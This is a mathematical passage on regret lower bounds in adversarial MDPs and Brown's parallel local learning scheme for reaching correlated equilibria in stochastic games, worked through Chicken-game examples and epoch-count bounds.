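If the formula is satisfiable, the best fixed policy earns K, so the learner fails at most K/(8N) times on average. By Markov's inequality, the chance of K/(2N) or more failures is at most 1/4. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the learner fails with probability at least 1/N in every episode, whatever happened in earlier ones. By the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, the chance of K/(2N) or fewer failures is then at most exp(−K/(2N²)) ≤ 0.14. Answering "satisfiable" if there are fewer than K/(2N) failures is therefore correct with probability at least 3/4, and repeating the test makes the chance of error as small as desired. This would put 3-SAT, and hence all of NP, in BPP.

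Brown handles this step with a standard online-to-batch reduction, which extracts a good policy from the learner's history. With the repaired MDPs, counting failures is enough. The hardness remains even if the learner sees the complete MDP after each episode, since whoever runs the test has the formula and can show it. The repair does not recover the factor of 7/8, but the regret theorem holds without it.

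### A learner that remembers the episode

The assumption that the learner plays a Markov policy in each episode is necessary. Without it, a player can earn 1 in all 35 MDPs even though the formula is unsatisfiable. The player plays 1 at step 1. If the episode continues, it plays 1 at step 2 if the state has stayed the same and 0 if the state has changed. In an all-negative clause, the variable changes between the steps, so 0 is right. In an MDP that compares copies 1 and 2, the variable stays the same, so 1 is right. When the player moves from "wait" to a variable, 0 is right again. All the other MDPs end at step 1. This policy works because the player can tell from its path which clause it is in, so it doesn't have to give a variable the same value in every clause.

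A general algorithm can exploit this. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026), in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses*, let the adversary control the transitions at Λ of the steps. Their learner records what happened at those steps and conditions its actions on the record. This gives the algorithm a description of its own behaviour that stays the same across episodes, which it can then optimise. If every transition is adversarial, Λ = H − 1, and the leading term of the regret is of order

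H·√(S^(H+1)·A^H·K),

with a running time polynomial in S^(H−1), A^(H−1), H and K. This bound holds against the best history-dependent policy, and so also against the best Markov policy. For H = 3, or any other constant, everything is polynomial in S and A.

So unless NP ⊆ BPP, Theorem 2 is false as printed if "algorithm" includes learners with memory, and no repair of the 3-SAT reduction can change that. The theorem is true of learners that play a Markov policy in each episode, which is a natural reading because Brown defines policies as functions of state and step. Corollary 2.1 needs the same restriction. At a constant horizon, Brown's result rules out running a low-regret learner over Markov policies as a black box, but low regret itself remains possible.

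### Parity and longer horizons

For learners with memory, the known hardness results require a growing horizon. An early hardness proof, published by Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour in 2004, ran into the difficulty just described because it assumed that the learner fixes a complete deterministic policy before each round. Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and Szepesvári (2013) pointed out in the first version of their paper that an online learner only has to choose an action for the state it is in, and they listed the question as open. The final version, *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues), notes that the 2004 claim has been retracted and gives a different argument, based on learning parities with noise.

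In that problem, a learner repeatedly sees a string x of n bits and predicts a label y. It competes with the best rule that reports whether the bits in some fixed subset have an odd sum. The labels may be noisy, and the best algorithm the paper cites takes time 2^O(n/log n). Cryptographers rely on the difficulty of this and related problems.

The reduction draws a graph with two nodes, a and b, in each layer. At layer i, the learner can switch sides if bit i of x is 1 and must stay on its side otherwise. A fixed policy that tries to switch at every layer in a chosen subset ends on side b exactly when the sum of those bits is odd. For x = 10101 and the subset {1, 2, 5}, the sum is even, so the path switches at layers 1 and 5 and ends on side a. The last edge has loss y on side a and 1 − y on side b, so a path's total loss is 1 if its final side predicts the wrong label and 0 otherwise.

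Memory doesn't help the learner, because the reduction works however the learner chooses its path. The learner's final position counts as its prediction of y, so low regret in the graph means low regret at predicting y. But the argument has a weaker foundation, since nobody has shown that learning noisy parities is NP-hard, and it requires a horizon of about half the number of states.

*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (Bai, Jin and Yu, 2020) obtains the same hardness from a two-player game with only two states and two actions per player, in which the opponent uses only Markov policies. Only the horizon H grows with the number of bits in the parity problem. If learning noisy parities is as hard as people think, the computation needed for low regret cannot be polynomial in H, even in games this small.

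### Lower bounds that computing power cannot remove

All these theorems are about how much computation the learner needs. When the learner sees only its own path and rewards, the number of episodes it needs can also be exponential in H, and a faster computer does not reduce that number.

Tian and colleagues prove this with a version of the combination lock from the previous section in which the learner cannot see which actions lead onwards. Each layer has two states, one on the right path and one off it, and the adversary swaps their labels at random in every episode. The right action depends on the label in such a way that one fixed Markov policy always opens the lock. But the labels look like coin tosses to the learner, so it learns nothing until the reward at the end, and a high reward requires H correct guesses in a row. The problem is as hard as a bandit with 2^H arms, and any learner,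 with or without memory, can have regret of order at least

min{ √(2^H·K), K }.

At H = 20, regret can grow linearly in K until K is on the order of a million. This can happen in a two-player zero-sum game with two states per layer, two actions for the learner and four for the opponent.

In that game the learner does not see the opponent's actions, but *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) shows that seeing them isn't enough either. In one of its examples, the game has constant size and the opponent never changes its policy, but that policy depends on the whole history of the episode. Such an opponent can choose the next state as if it depended on a hidden variable, so the learner faces a partially observed problem, and its regret against the best Markov policy can be of order min{K, 2^H}. In another example, the opponent picks at random from H Markov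 policies in each episode, and the lower bound is only a factor of H smaller.

If the opponent reveals its complete policy after each episode, a polynomial number of episodes is again enough for low regret against the best Markov policy, but the computation is still hard. Liu and colleagues prove that, unless NP ⊆ BPP, no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret of poly(S, A, H) · K^(1−c) for any constant c > 0, even if the learner knows the game and the opponent draws from a small, known set of Markov policies. Their proof, which also lets the horizon grow, uses a different reduction from 3-SAT, due to Steimle and colleagues, so it does not depend on Brown's.

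Two papers from 2026 settle most of what remained about the dependence on H. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, give matching upper and lower bounds against history-dependent policies, and Schlisselberg and colleagues do the same against Markov policies for several kinds of feedback. Up to logarithmic factors, and powers of H in the first two rows, the best possible regret is:

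| What the learner sees after an episode | Benchmark | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Its own path and rewards | Best history-dependent policy | √((SA)^H·K) |
| Its own path and rewards | Best Markov policy | √(A^H·S·K) |
| All transition probabilities, its own rewards | Best Markov policy | between √(H³SAK) and √(H³S²AK) |
| All transition probabilities and all rewards | Best Markov policy | √(H³SK) |

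The exponential factor disappears when the learner sees the transitions, even if it still sees only its own rewards. The second row also improves on treating each of the A^(SH) Markov policies as a separate arm. If an episode's transitions are deterministic, policies that would take the same H actions in it have the same outcome, so one episode provides information about all of them. The toy game from the first section has 4,096 policies per player but only 16 action sequences. Schlisselberg and colleagues still keep a weight for every policy, so their algorithm reduces the number of episodes needed but not the computation.

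### When the opponents are learning too

One alternative is to aim for a weaker guarantee. In a two-player zero-sum game, Tian and colleagues guarantee a learner close to the minimax value, the most it could secure against the worst opponent, with a shortfall of order K^(2/3) over K episodes. This guarantee is useful to the individual player but does not produce a correlated equilibrium in general games. In Chicken, a driver can secure 2 by giving way. If both drivers always give way, each gets 6, well above 2, but either would gain by daring.

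The alternative is to give up the guarantee against arbitrary opponents. The opponents in these proofs relabel states at random or feed the learner parity examples, regardless of their own rewards. A player who runs a learning algorithm to raise its own reward has no reason to do this, and when everyone runs the same algorithm, its designer decides how all of them behave. Brown points out that even in one-shot games, learners that face copies of themselves converge faster than the lower bounds for adversarial play allow.

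The lower bounds therefore rule out reaching an equilibrium by giving each player a regret guarantee that holds whatever the others do, from which the equilibrium would follow without further analysis. They do not rule out an algorithm that reaches an equilibrium only when all players use it, though a separate theorem shows that keeping regret low during learning is hard even then. A convergence proof for such an algorithm has to analyse all the learners together, including how each one's changing behaviour affects the values the others are trying to estimate.

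## Parallel local learning: Brown's epoch scheme

In parallel local learning (PLL), the players cannot choose which state to sample. They play complete episodes, learn at every pair they visit, and settle their value estimates from the last step backwards. Brown proves that the resulting record of play is an ε-EFCE with high probability if every player runs the algorithm.

The main obstacle is that a small change in an estimate can lead the players to different states. As *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (2026) points out, a deviation in a stochastic game changes both what the players earn immediately and how often they reach later states. In the two-step game, a fall in the first player's estimate for Chicken from 4.1 to 3.9 kept both players away from it. PLL holds all estimates fixed for long stretches of play, and when an estimate changes, the players discard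 everything they learned at earlier steps.

### The algorithm

For each pair (s, h), player i keeps a copy of Blum and Mansour's swap-regret learner, a value estimate V̂ᵢ(s, h), a visit counter, and a flag for whether the pair is locked. At the start, every pair is unlocked, every counter is zero, and every estimate is H − h + 1, the most a player can earn from step h to the end of the episode. As before, V̂ᵢ(s, H+1) = 0.

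The players then repeat the following epoch:

1. Play L episodes. On reaching (s, h), take the action that this pair's learner proposes. After earning r and moving to s′, give the learner the payoff (r + V̂ᵢ(s′, h+1)) / (H − h + 1) and add 1 to the pair's counter. Restart the learner after every B visits. Learners at pairs that the players did not visit stay as they were.
2. After the last episode, look for unlocked pairs whose counters have reached a threshold of T visits. If there are none, stop.
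3. Otherwise, find the latest step h that has such a pair. Lock every such pair at step h, and replace its estimate with the average of r + V̂ᵢ(s′, h+1) over the T visits.
4. Reset every pair at the steps before h. Unlock it, set its counter to zero, start a new learner, and put its estimate back to the maximum.

In step 1 the learner counts the estimate for the next pair, not what the player actually earns in the rest of the episode. So as long as the estimates for step 4 stay fixed, a learner at step 3 faces the same one-shot game with noisy payoffs on every visit, just as it would in BILL, even while the players are still learning at step 4. The players can therefore learn at all the pairs in parallel.

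The scheme locks pairs at only one step h per epoch because a pair at an earlier step may also have passed the threshold, but its learners used estimates that are about to change. Pairs at step h and later keep their counters and learners in the next epoch, since their payoffs depend only on estimates for steps after h.

The high starting values and visit threshold resemble those of *R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002), an older algorithm for two-player zero-sum games. In *R-max*, a single agent assumes the maximum reward for every combination of a state and a joint action until it has tried that combination often enough to mark it as known. A known entry stays known because it describes rewards and transition probabilities, which do not change. A locked pair in PLL describes what a player earns when everyone runs a learner there, which depends on the estimates for later steps, so the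 players must be able to unlock it. In return, they do not have to store an entry for each of up to A^m joint actions per state, which Brown rules out as impractical for games with many players.

### The constants

| Quantity | Size | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| B, visits in one run of a learner | B(ε/16H), of order A³H² log A / ε² | Low expected swap regret in each run |
| W, runs in one batch | order S⁴H⁷/ε², up to logarithmic factors | Average rewards and transitions close to their expected values |
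| T, visits before locking | 16H²WB/ε | An unfinished batch makes up only a small part of the record |
| L, episodes in one epoch | order S²H⁴WB/ε² | Enough visits to every pair that the players reach reasonably often |

The appendix of Brown's paper gives the exact values. W is the larger of two numbers,

W₁ = 128 S⁴H⁶ log(2S/δ′) / ε² and W₂ = 512 H⁴ log(5m/δ′) / ε².

W₂ comes from the analysis of restarted learners and makes each player's average reward accurate to within ε/16H² on a scale of 0 to 1. W₁ is larger because the players' movements must also be predictable, and errors in predicting them build up from one step to the next. δ′ is the chance of failure allowed for a single batch. The bounds must hold for every batch in every epoch, and the number of epochs may be exponential in H, so log(1/δ′) is of order H, which turns H⁶ into H⁷ in the table.

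T is 16H²/ε times the batch size. When the algorithm stops, the last batch at a pair may be incomplete, and nothing useful is known about the play in it. But this batch makes up at most ε/16H² of the record at a locked pair, so even the worst possible play in it adds no more than that to the average regret.

L has to satisfy two conditions:

L ≥ 64 S²H³WB/ε and L ≥ 256 SH⁴WB/ε².

The first keeps incomplete batches from distorting an epoch's visit frequencies, and the second gives frequently visited pairs their T visits. Substituting the sizes of W and B gives an epoch length of about S⁶A³H¹³/ε⁶ episodes. For the toy game (S = 3, A = 2, H = 4, ε = 0.1), that is 4 × 10¹⁷ episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms, compared with 4 × 10⁹ samples for all of BILL. The epoch length is still polynomial in every parameter. The exponential growth comes from the number of epochs, which the next section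 derives.

### How the players stay synchronised

Brown notes that when everyone uses PLL, the players lock and unlock pairs at the same time. They don't need to exchange messages to do this, because every decision to restart, lock, reset or stop depends only on visit counts. All the players see the same state at the same step, so their counters always match. They also compute the same B, T and L, if they agree on S, A, H, m, ε and δ and start counting at the same episode.

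The value estimates are private and can differ widely. One player may lock Chicken at 2 while the other locks it at 7, but they still agree on when to lock. A rule such as "lock the pair when your average reward has settled" would cause disagreement, since one player's average may settle long before another's. A player running PLL never has to see anyone else's actions or rewards, but it does have to recognise the state. If it could not tell two states apart, its counters would soon differ from the others', and it would restart its learners in the middle of their runs.

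Common phases have long been used in this field. In *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games* (2015), players keep their policies constant during long exploration phases so that each can learn in a stationary environment. PLL keeps only the value estimates constant and lets the players' policies change within an epoch. This works because the learners' swap-regret bound holds against changing opponents in a one-shot game.

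*Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning* (2023) calls synchronised policy changes "a common and restrictive assumption" and drops it for weakly acyclic games, a class that includes games in which all players share the same reward. PLL relies heavily on this assumption because its proof needs every player's run at a pair to begin on the same visit. Algorithms for general games can also work without it. In *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Decentralized General-Sum Markov Games*, Mao and Başar (2021) analyse V-learning (covered in a later section), in which each player uses only its own observations and need not know that other players exist.

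### Two runs of the Chicken game

In the two-step game, the players reach Chicken only if both enter at step 1. Otherwise, they spend step 2 in the quiet state. On the original payoff scale, a player can earn at most 7 at step 2, so both states start with an estimate of 7. The step 2 estimates determine the game the learners face at step 1. The last column assumes that the players have locked Chicken at 5 each.

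| Choices at step 1 | Epoch 1 | Quiet state locked at 3 | Chicken locked at 5 as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both enter | 7, 7 | 7, 7 | 5, 5 |
| Only the first enters | 7, 8 | 3, 4 | 3, 4 |
| Only the second enters | 8, 7 | 4, 3 | 4, 3 |
| Neither enters | 8, 8 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |

In epoch 1, staying out is better by 1 whatever the other player does. The high estimate for Chicken does not attract either player, because they overestimate the quiet state just as much. Both learners soon stay out nearly all the time. The starting pair and the quiet state both pass the threshold. The quiet state is at the later step, so the players lock it at 3 and reset the starting pair.

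Whether Chicken also passes the threshold depends on how often both players enter while exploring. For S = 3, H = 2 and the smallest permitted L, an epoch is 192/ε times as long as the threshold. At ε = 0.1, Chicken therefore passes within one epoch if the players visit it in at least one of every 1,920 episodes. Suppose they visit it less often than that.

In epoch 2, a player does better by entering if the other enters with probability above 1/4. The two runs differ in where the learners start.

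**Chicken gets locked.** Suppose the learners start by choosing each action half the time. Entering is then worth 5 on average and staying out 4, so both players drift towards entering, and they play Chicken in most of the episodes. Both Chicken and the starting pair pass the threshold. The players lock Chicken, with a value of 5 each if its learners average that much, and reset the starting pair, whose learners had been valuing Chicken at 7. In epoch 3 they learn at the starting pair again with the new estimate. Entering is now worthwhile only if the other player enters at least half the time, and the learners may settle on either outcome. Either way, the starting pair passes the threshold and the players lock it. No unlocked pair passes in epoch 4, so the players stop.

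**Chicken stays unlocked.** Low swap regret is compatible with any starting point, so the learners could also start by entering only 1% of the time. Entering then seems to be worth 3.04, against 4 for staying out, so they keep staying out. If they explore independently, they meet in Chicken about once in 10,000 episodes. They may never meet there, but the algorithm does the same either way, because even three epochs at that rate bring the counter to only 0.58 of the threshold. In epoch 2 the only unlocked pair to pass is the starting pair, which the players lock at about 4. In epoch 3 nothing passes and they stop. Chicken still has its original estimate of 7, and the players have little or no record of how to play it.

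Slightly more exploration would cause a locked pair to be reset. Suppose the players play Chicken once in 5,000 episodes. Chicken's counter reaches 0.77 of the threshold after two epochs and passes it in the third. By then the players have locked the starting pair at 4, and they have to unlock it. If they lock Chicken at 5, they may now settle on entering, which would raise the starting pair's value from 4 to 5. In a longer game, players at the step before would have been relying on the estimate of 4, which would then be too low. An old estimate is not a safe upper bound, so PLL returns a pair's estimate to the maximum when it resets the pair.

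In PLL, a player who values Chicken at 3.9 can stop visiting it only after T visits. At ε = 0.1, the locked estimate is then almost certainly within 0.022 of the player's average reward under the stored record, on Chicken's own scale. Chicken stays locked and keeps its record, so the players don't need to go back. A temporary dip in the average cannot make them stop visiting either, because the estimate stays at 7 until the end of the epoch.

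### Why the result is an equilibrium

When PLL stops, let D(s, h) be the uniform distribution over the joint actions that the players took at (s, h) since that pair's last reset. If they took none, D(s, h) can be any distribution. The output D draws a joint action from D(s, h) at each pair, independently of the other pairs. Brown's Theorem 5 states that D is an ε-EFCE with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof first bounds how often the players reach unlocked pairs under D and then adds up the regret.

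#### Frequently visited pairs get locked

With the estimates of one epoch held fixed, the runs of B visits to a given pair (s, h) are independent repetitions of the same random process, which has an average distribution over next states. Combining these average distributions from step 1 onwards gives a probability q(s, h) that the players reach (s, h) in an episode.

By Hoeffding's inequality, the next states in a batch of W runs follow their average distribution to within ε/32SH³. (The measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any set of states.) Incomplete batches add at most as much again. The errors accumulate over at most H steps, so the share of episodes in which the players actually visit a pair differs from q by at most ε/16SH². A pair with q of at least ε/8SH² therefore receives at least

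(ε/8SH² − ε/16SH²) · L = εL/16SH²

visits, and the second condition on L makes this at least T. Such a pair passes the threshold.

No unlocked pair passes in the final epoch, so every pair unlocked at the end has q below ε/8SH². There are at most S such pairs at each step, so the players reach an unlocked pair at any given step with probability at most ε/8H².

#### Unlocked pairs stay rare under D

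This bound is about the learners' average behaviour, whereas D replays a finite record. At a locked pair, the next state under D follows the learners' average distribution to within ε/8H², which covers both sampling error and the incomplete batch. At an unlocked pair it may be completely different, but the players seldom get there. Each earlier step therefore adds at most ε/8H² for locked pairs and ε/8H² for unlocked ones. Under D, the probability of being at an unlocked pair at step h is at most

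ε/8H² + (h − 1) · ε/4H² ≤ εh/4H².

(Lemma 9 in the paper prints this bound with H in place of H². The proof derives the smaller bound and then uses it, and the larger one would not be enough for long horizons.)

#### Overestimates do little harm

The estimates at unlocked pairs may be far too high, as with Chicken at 7 in the second run. The analysis handles them with an imaginary game in which a player who reaches an unlocked pair at step h collects the full H − h + 1 for the rest of the episode. Those estimates are exact in this game. Let R be the most a player could gain in it by deviating from D.

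A deviating player earns no more in the real game than in the imaginary one, because no real reward exceeds the maximum. An obedient player may earn less in the real game, but only in episodes that reach an unlocked pair. The gain from deviating in the real game is therefore at most

R + Σₕ (H − h + 1) · εh/4H².

The argument needs a bound on how often obedient players reach unlocked pairs, but none for deviating players. A deviation might lead to an unlocked pair in every episode, but the deviator's value there still cannot exceed the existing estimate. Brafman and Tennenholtz use a similar comparison for R-max. The agent's value in its optimistic model exceeds its real value by at most the probability of reaching an unknown entry times the maximum reward. So if the agent receives much less reward than the model predicts, it must be reaching unknown entries often and learning from them.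 They also observe that the other player can keep some entries unknown forever without hurting the agent.

The second run of the Chicken game shows how small the loss is. Suppose that the record at Chicken consists of a single visit in which both players dared and got 0. D then recommends that both dare, and a player could gain 2 by giving way. Both players enter in only one episode in 10,000, so the average gain is 0.0002. With payoffs up to 7 and ε = 0.1, an ε-EFCE allows a gain of up to 1.4 over the episode. Entering deliberately doesn't help, since a player who enters while the other stays out gets 3 instead of 4. BILL would also have found an equilibrium of Chicken, because it samples every pair, whereas PLL guarantees only that D is close to an equilibrium from the start of the episode.

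#### Adding up the regret

It remains to bound R. At each locked pair, the players have completed enough runs for the bounds on restarted learners to apply. Measured on a scale of 0 to 1 and including the incomplete batch, the swap regret κ and the value error η at a single pair are at most

κ = ε/4H + ε/8H² and η = ε/8H².

These errors build up from step to step as they do in BILL: the regret at a pair is at most the local regret plus twice the downstream error plus the downstream regret. Over H steps, this gives

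R ≤ κH(H+1)/2 + η(H−1)H(H+1)/3.

Brown rounds the right-hand side up to ε/4 + ε/16 + εH/8 + ε/8H + εH/24. The sum for the unlocked pairs comes to ε(H+1)(H+2)/24H, which is at most εH/4. The total gain from deviating is therefore at most

ε/4 + ε/16 + εH/8 + ε/8H + εH/24 + εH/4 < 0.855 εH.

The constant 0.855 is needed only at H = 1, where the left-hand side is 0.854ε. As H grows, the sum approaches (5/12)εH. Without the rounding, the two parts add up to 5ε(H+1)(2H+1)/(48H), which is 0.39εH for two steps and approaches 0.21εH for long horizons. The constants could be somewhat smaller, but this would not change how the algorithm scales with H.

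The proof relies on three groups of events: visits in every epoch follow q, the stored records reproduce the learners' average movements, and the regret and value bounds hold at every pair. Each group fails with probability at most δ/3.

### An equilibrium that the players did not play

In a one-shot game, if the players have low swap regret, the history of play is an approximate correlated equilibrium. PLL converges in a different sense, because D leaves out what the players did at a pair before its last reset and combines joint actions from different episodes.

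In the first run of the Chicken game, for example, the record at the starting pair comes from epochs 3 and 4. The record at Chicken also includes epoch 2, when the players entered because they overestimated its value. D may draw a decision to enter from epoch 4 and then a joint action at Chicken from epoch 2.

The complete history can be far from an equilibrium even when D is close to one. Change the first run so that the learners at Chicken always settle on the outcome in which the first player gives way and the second dares, worth 2 and 7. In epoch 2 the first player enters in nearly every episode and gets 2, although it would have got 4 by staying out. Its learner at step 1 has low regret in the game it is given, but that game counts Chicken as 7. At the end of the epoch the first player locks Chicken at 2, and it stays out in epochs 3 and 4, as it did in epoch 1. Over the four epochs,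 its regret for not always staying out is about

(0 + 2 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.5

per episode, or 0.07 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. A smaller ε does not reduce this, because it lengthens all four epochs equally. At ε = 0.01 the permitted gain is εH = 0.02, so the uniform mixture of the policies that the players used is not even an ε-CCE. D, in which the first player stays out, is an ε-EFCE. Brown accordingly says that PLL generates an equilibrium but "is not itself a no-regret algorithm".

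Dropping the early epochs from the history would not be enough. Even after the estimates are final, the learners at different steps may change their behaviour in sync, so that an opponent's action at step 1 reveals its action at step 2. A player with a memory can profit from this, as in the earlier coin-tossing example, but not under D, which draws the actions at the two steps independently.

The players also cannot simply start playing D when PLL stops. Each player remembers its own action on every visit, so together they hold the whole record, but to reproduce a joint action they must all pick the same visit. Picking visits privately at random would destroy the correlation between their actions. They need a common random number at each step, which a later section discusses under shared randomness.

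*Regret Minimization and Convergence to Equilibria in General-sum Markov Games* (2022) obtains the more traditional kind of convergence. When all players use its algorithm, each has sublinear swap regret, and the empirical distribution of their policies approaches a correlated equilibrium. But the algorithm requires either exact knowledge of the value of every action at every state or an assumption that guarantees a minimum probability of reaching each state. PLL needs neither. Foster and colleagues ask whether independent learners in a general game can play near-equilibrium strategies throughout learning. PLL doesn't answer this question, because its guarantee covers only the distribution that the players assemble at the end.

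## Where the exponential dependence on the horizon comes from

Every epoch of PLL except the last locks at least one pair, but it can also undo earlier locks, so the number of epochs may grow exponentially. In a game with ten states and ten steps, locking a single pair at step 10 resets all 90 pairs at the earlier steps.

### Counting the epochs

Let g(h) be the largest number of epochs in which the players can lock the same pair at step h. The players never reset a pair at step H because no step comes after it, so g(H) = 1.

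At an earlier step, the players can lock a pair a second time only after a reset, which happens only when they lock something at a later step. The first lock has to wait for a later step too. An epoch spreads its L visits to step H over at most S pairs, so at least one of them gets L/S visits, far more than the threshold T. The first epoch therefore always locks at step H. So each time the players lock a given pair at step h, they must have locked something at a later step since the previous time. With S pairs at each later step, this gives

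g(h) = S · [ g(h+1) + g(h+2) + … + g(H) ].

So g(H−1) = S. From step H − 2 backwards, the terms after g(h+1) add up to g(h+1) when multiplied by S, so g(h) = (S+1) · g(h+1). The solution is

g(H−k) = S(S+1)^(k−1) for k ≥ 1.

At most S · [g(1) + … + g(H)] epochs lock anything. This bound equals S(S+1)^(H−1), the value the recursion would give for a step 0. Nothing passes the threshold in the final epoch, which adds one more, so there are at most S(S+1)^(H−1) + 1 epochs in total.

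Brown's Lemma 3 has the larger bound (S+1)^H + 1 because it also uses the factor S + 1 at step H − 1, where the recursion gives only S. With two states and three steps, the exact solution of the recursion is 19 and Brown's bound is 28. With ten states and ten steps, they are about 24 billion and 26 billion.

Both are higher than they need to be. Some pair at every step passes the threshold in every epoch, so the players cannot lock anything at step h while all the pairs at step h + 1 are unlocked. After a lock at step 3 has reset steps 1 and 2, they must lock something at step 2 before they can return to step 1. Each lock of a given pair at step h therefore needs a new lock at step h + 1 itself, and g(h) is at most S · g(h+1). This gives g(h) ≤ S^(H−h) and at most S + S² + … + S^H + 1 epochs. For two states and three steps:

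| Epochs that lock a pair at | Recursion | Sharper count |
|---|---|---|
| Step 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Step 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Step 1 | 12 | 8 |
| Total, with the final epoch | 19 | 15 |

For ten states and ten steps, the sharper count is 11,111,111,111 epochs, which is still exponential in H. Its difference from the recursion's bound matters most when there is only one state. PLL then locks one step per epoch, from the last to the first, and stops after H + 1 epochs. This matches the sharper count, while the recursion gives an upper bound of 2^(H−1) + 1.

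In the two-step game with Chicken, the players can need the maximum number of epochs given by the sharper count. The game has one pair at step 1 and two at step 2, so the maximum is 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. The players reach it if they lock the quiet state, then the starting pair, then Chicken, which accumulates visits slowly, and then the starting pair again.

### From epochs to episodes

Multiplying Brown's bound by the length of an epoch gives the total number of episodes, up to logarithmic factors:

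S⁶ A³ H¹³ (S+1)^H / ε⁶.

Each player updates one learner per step, in time polynomial in A, so the running time has the same form. If ε bounds the gain over the whole episode instead of the average gain per step, H¹³ becomes H¹⁹. The constants in Brown's appendix allow shorter epochs than those in the main text, by a factor of S or H/ε, whichever is smaller.

For a constant horizon, the expression is polynomial. At H = 3, for example, it grows as S⁹A³/ε⁶. If the number of states is instead fixed at two or more, the expression grows exponentially with the horizon.

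The number of epochs also affects the epoch length, through the failure probability δ′ allowed for each batch. An epoch has LH steps and so at most LH/(WB) complete batches, and Brown sets

δ′ = δ · WB / ( 3LH · ((S+1)^H + 1) ).

W depends on δ′ only through log(1/δ′), and the factor (S+1)^H adds H log(S+1) to that logarithm. The H¹³ term already includes this extra factor of H. With ten states, ten steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, guarding against failure in 26 billion epochs instead of one makes the batches only about 1.8 times as large.

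The polynomial factors in PLL's bound are so large that the exponential factor matters little at short horizons. For the toy game with S = 3, A = 2, H = 4 and ε = 0.1, an epoch takes about 4 × 10¹⁷ episodes and the sharper count allows 121 epochs, for a total of about 5 × 10¹⁹ episodes. Treating every policy as a single action took only 5.7 × 10¹³ episodes. But that method's bound grows by a factor of about A^(3S) = 512 with every extra step, while PLL's exponential factor grows only by a factor of 3 or 4. Ignoring constants and logarithms, PLL's bound is the smaller of the two from H = 9 on.

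### Why a late change undoes earlier work

With a single player, resetting every earlier pair after each lock would be wasteful when the new estimate is close to the old one. The best achievable value at a pair is a maximum over actions, so if every later estimate changes by at most 0.2, that maximum also changes by at most 0.2. The player might switch to another action and visit different states, but its earlier value estimates would still be nearly right.

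With several players, a small change in one player's estimate can cause a large change in another's value. In the two-step game, the first player stays out once its estimate for Chicken falls from 4.1 to 3.9. The second player's best response is then to stay out too, which gives it 4 instead of, say, the 5.8 that Chicken was worth to it. A change of 0.2 in the first player's estimate has lowered the second player's value by 1.8 and ended nearly all visits to Chicken. If a step came before this one, the second player's estimate at that earlier step would now be 1.8 too high, and its learner there would have been using the wrong payoffs.

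When Chicken is worth 5 to each player, a small change in payoffs early in a run may move the learners from one equilibrium of the first step to the other, even if they don't cross such a threshold. Brown calls this sensitivity a key difficulty in the analysis.

These new visits can start another round of resets. Suppose the players lock a pair at step 9 and relearn steps 1 to 8. Their new behaviour may take them to a state at step 10 that they have hardly visited. Locking that state changes the game at step 9, so they must discard what they learned at steps 1 to 9. The recursion counts the worst case, in which each late lock comes only after the players have exhausted every sequence of earlier locks.

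### Does any game need that many epochs?

Lemma 3 is only an upper bound. Brown gives no game that forces PLL to use exponentially many epochs, and nobody seems to have published one since. An idealised example shows that the locking rules alone allow exponentially many epochs, but also why it is hard to turn the example into a proof about real learners.

At step 1, a player chooses one of k corridors and stays in it until step H. The only reward is a small bonus for choosing a corridor, which is largest for corridor 1 and smallest for corridor k. The other players' actions don't matter. Suppose the player's learner always takes the action that looks best. An unlocked corridor appears to be worth H − 1 and a fully locked one is worth nothing, so the player enters the first corridor that it has not fully locked.

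With two corridors, A and B, and three steps, the epochs go as follows:

1. The player enters A and locks it at step 3.
2. It enters A again and locks it at step 2.
3. It enters B and locks it at step 3, which resets A at step 2.
4. It returns to A and locks it at step 2.
5. It enters B and locks it at step 2.
6. It locks the starting pair.
7. Nothing passes the threshold, and it stops.

In general, let N(k, d) be the number of epochs needed to lock k corridors with d unlocked steps each. The player first locks k − 1 corridors completely. It then locks the last step of the remaining one, which resets all the earlier steps in every corridor. So

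N(k, d) = N(k−1, d) + 1 + N(k, d−1).

Apart from the 1, this is the rule for Pascal's triangle, and N(k, d) + 1 is the number of ways to choose k objects from k + d. With 10 corridors and 11 steps, the player needs 184,757 epochs. Each extra step multiplies the number of epochs by nearly 4 if the number of corridors grows with the horizon. With a fixed number of corridors, the growth is only polynomial in H, so the example does not match the upper bound.

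A real learner under bandit feedback has to try the other actions occasionally, and those visits accumulate. Suppose every corridor receives at least a share p of the episodes in each epoch. Every counter then reaches T within P epochs of its last reset, where P is T/(pL) rounded up. The players lock all of step H within P epochs, all of step H − 1 within another P, and so on, so they stop after at most HP + 1 epochs. In the game with 10 corridors and 11 steps, at ε = 0.1, P is 1 if the player enters each corridor in at least one of every 213,000 episodes. PLL then stops after 12 epochs instead of 184,757.

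A game that forces exponentially many epochs would therefore need states that exploration hardly ever reaches, such as those at the end of the combination lock. Its value estimates would also have to lead the players to these states one at a time, in the most wasteful order. Whether such a game exists for Blum and Mansour's learner is an open question. The proof of Lemma 3 uses only the locking rules, so it cannot rule one out.

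### Unrolling the game into a tree

The players could avoid resets by turning the stochastic game into a tree and using an algorithm for extensive-form games. Jin and colleagues describe extensive-form games as Markov games in which each state can be reached from only one state at the previous step. Most stochastic games lack this property, which is why the tree needs so many copies of each state.

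In these algorithms, a player learns separately at each of its information sets, which are the situations it can tell apart. The algorithms also assume perfect recall, meaning that players remember all their earlier observations and actions. A player with A actions therefore has at least (A^H − 1)/(A − 1) information sets, even if the state never changes. *Adapting to game trees in zero-sum imperfect information games* (2022) gives this lower bound, which is about 1.1 billion for ten actions and ten steps. PLL would keep ten learners in such a game and finish in 11 epochs.

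When the state does change, a player that remembers states and its own actions can have S(SA)^(h−1) different histories at step h. The toy game then has 777 information sets (3 + 18 + 108 + 648), compared with 12 state-step pairs.

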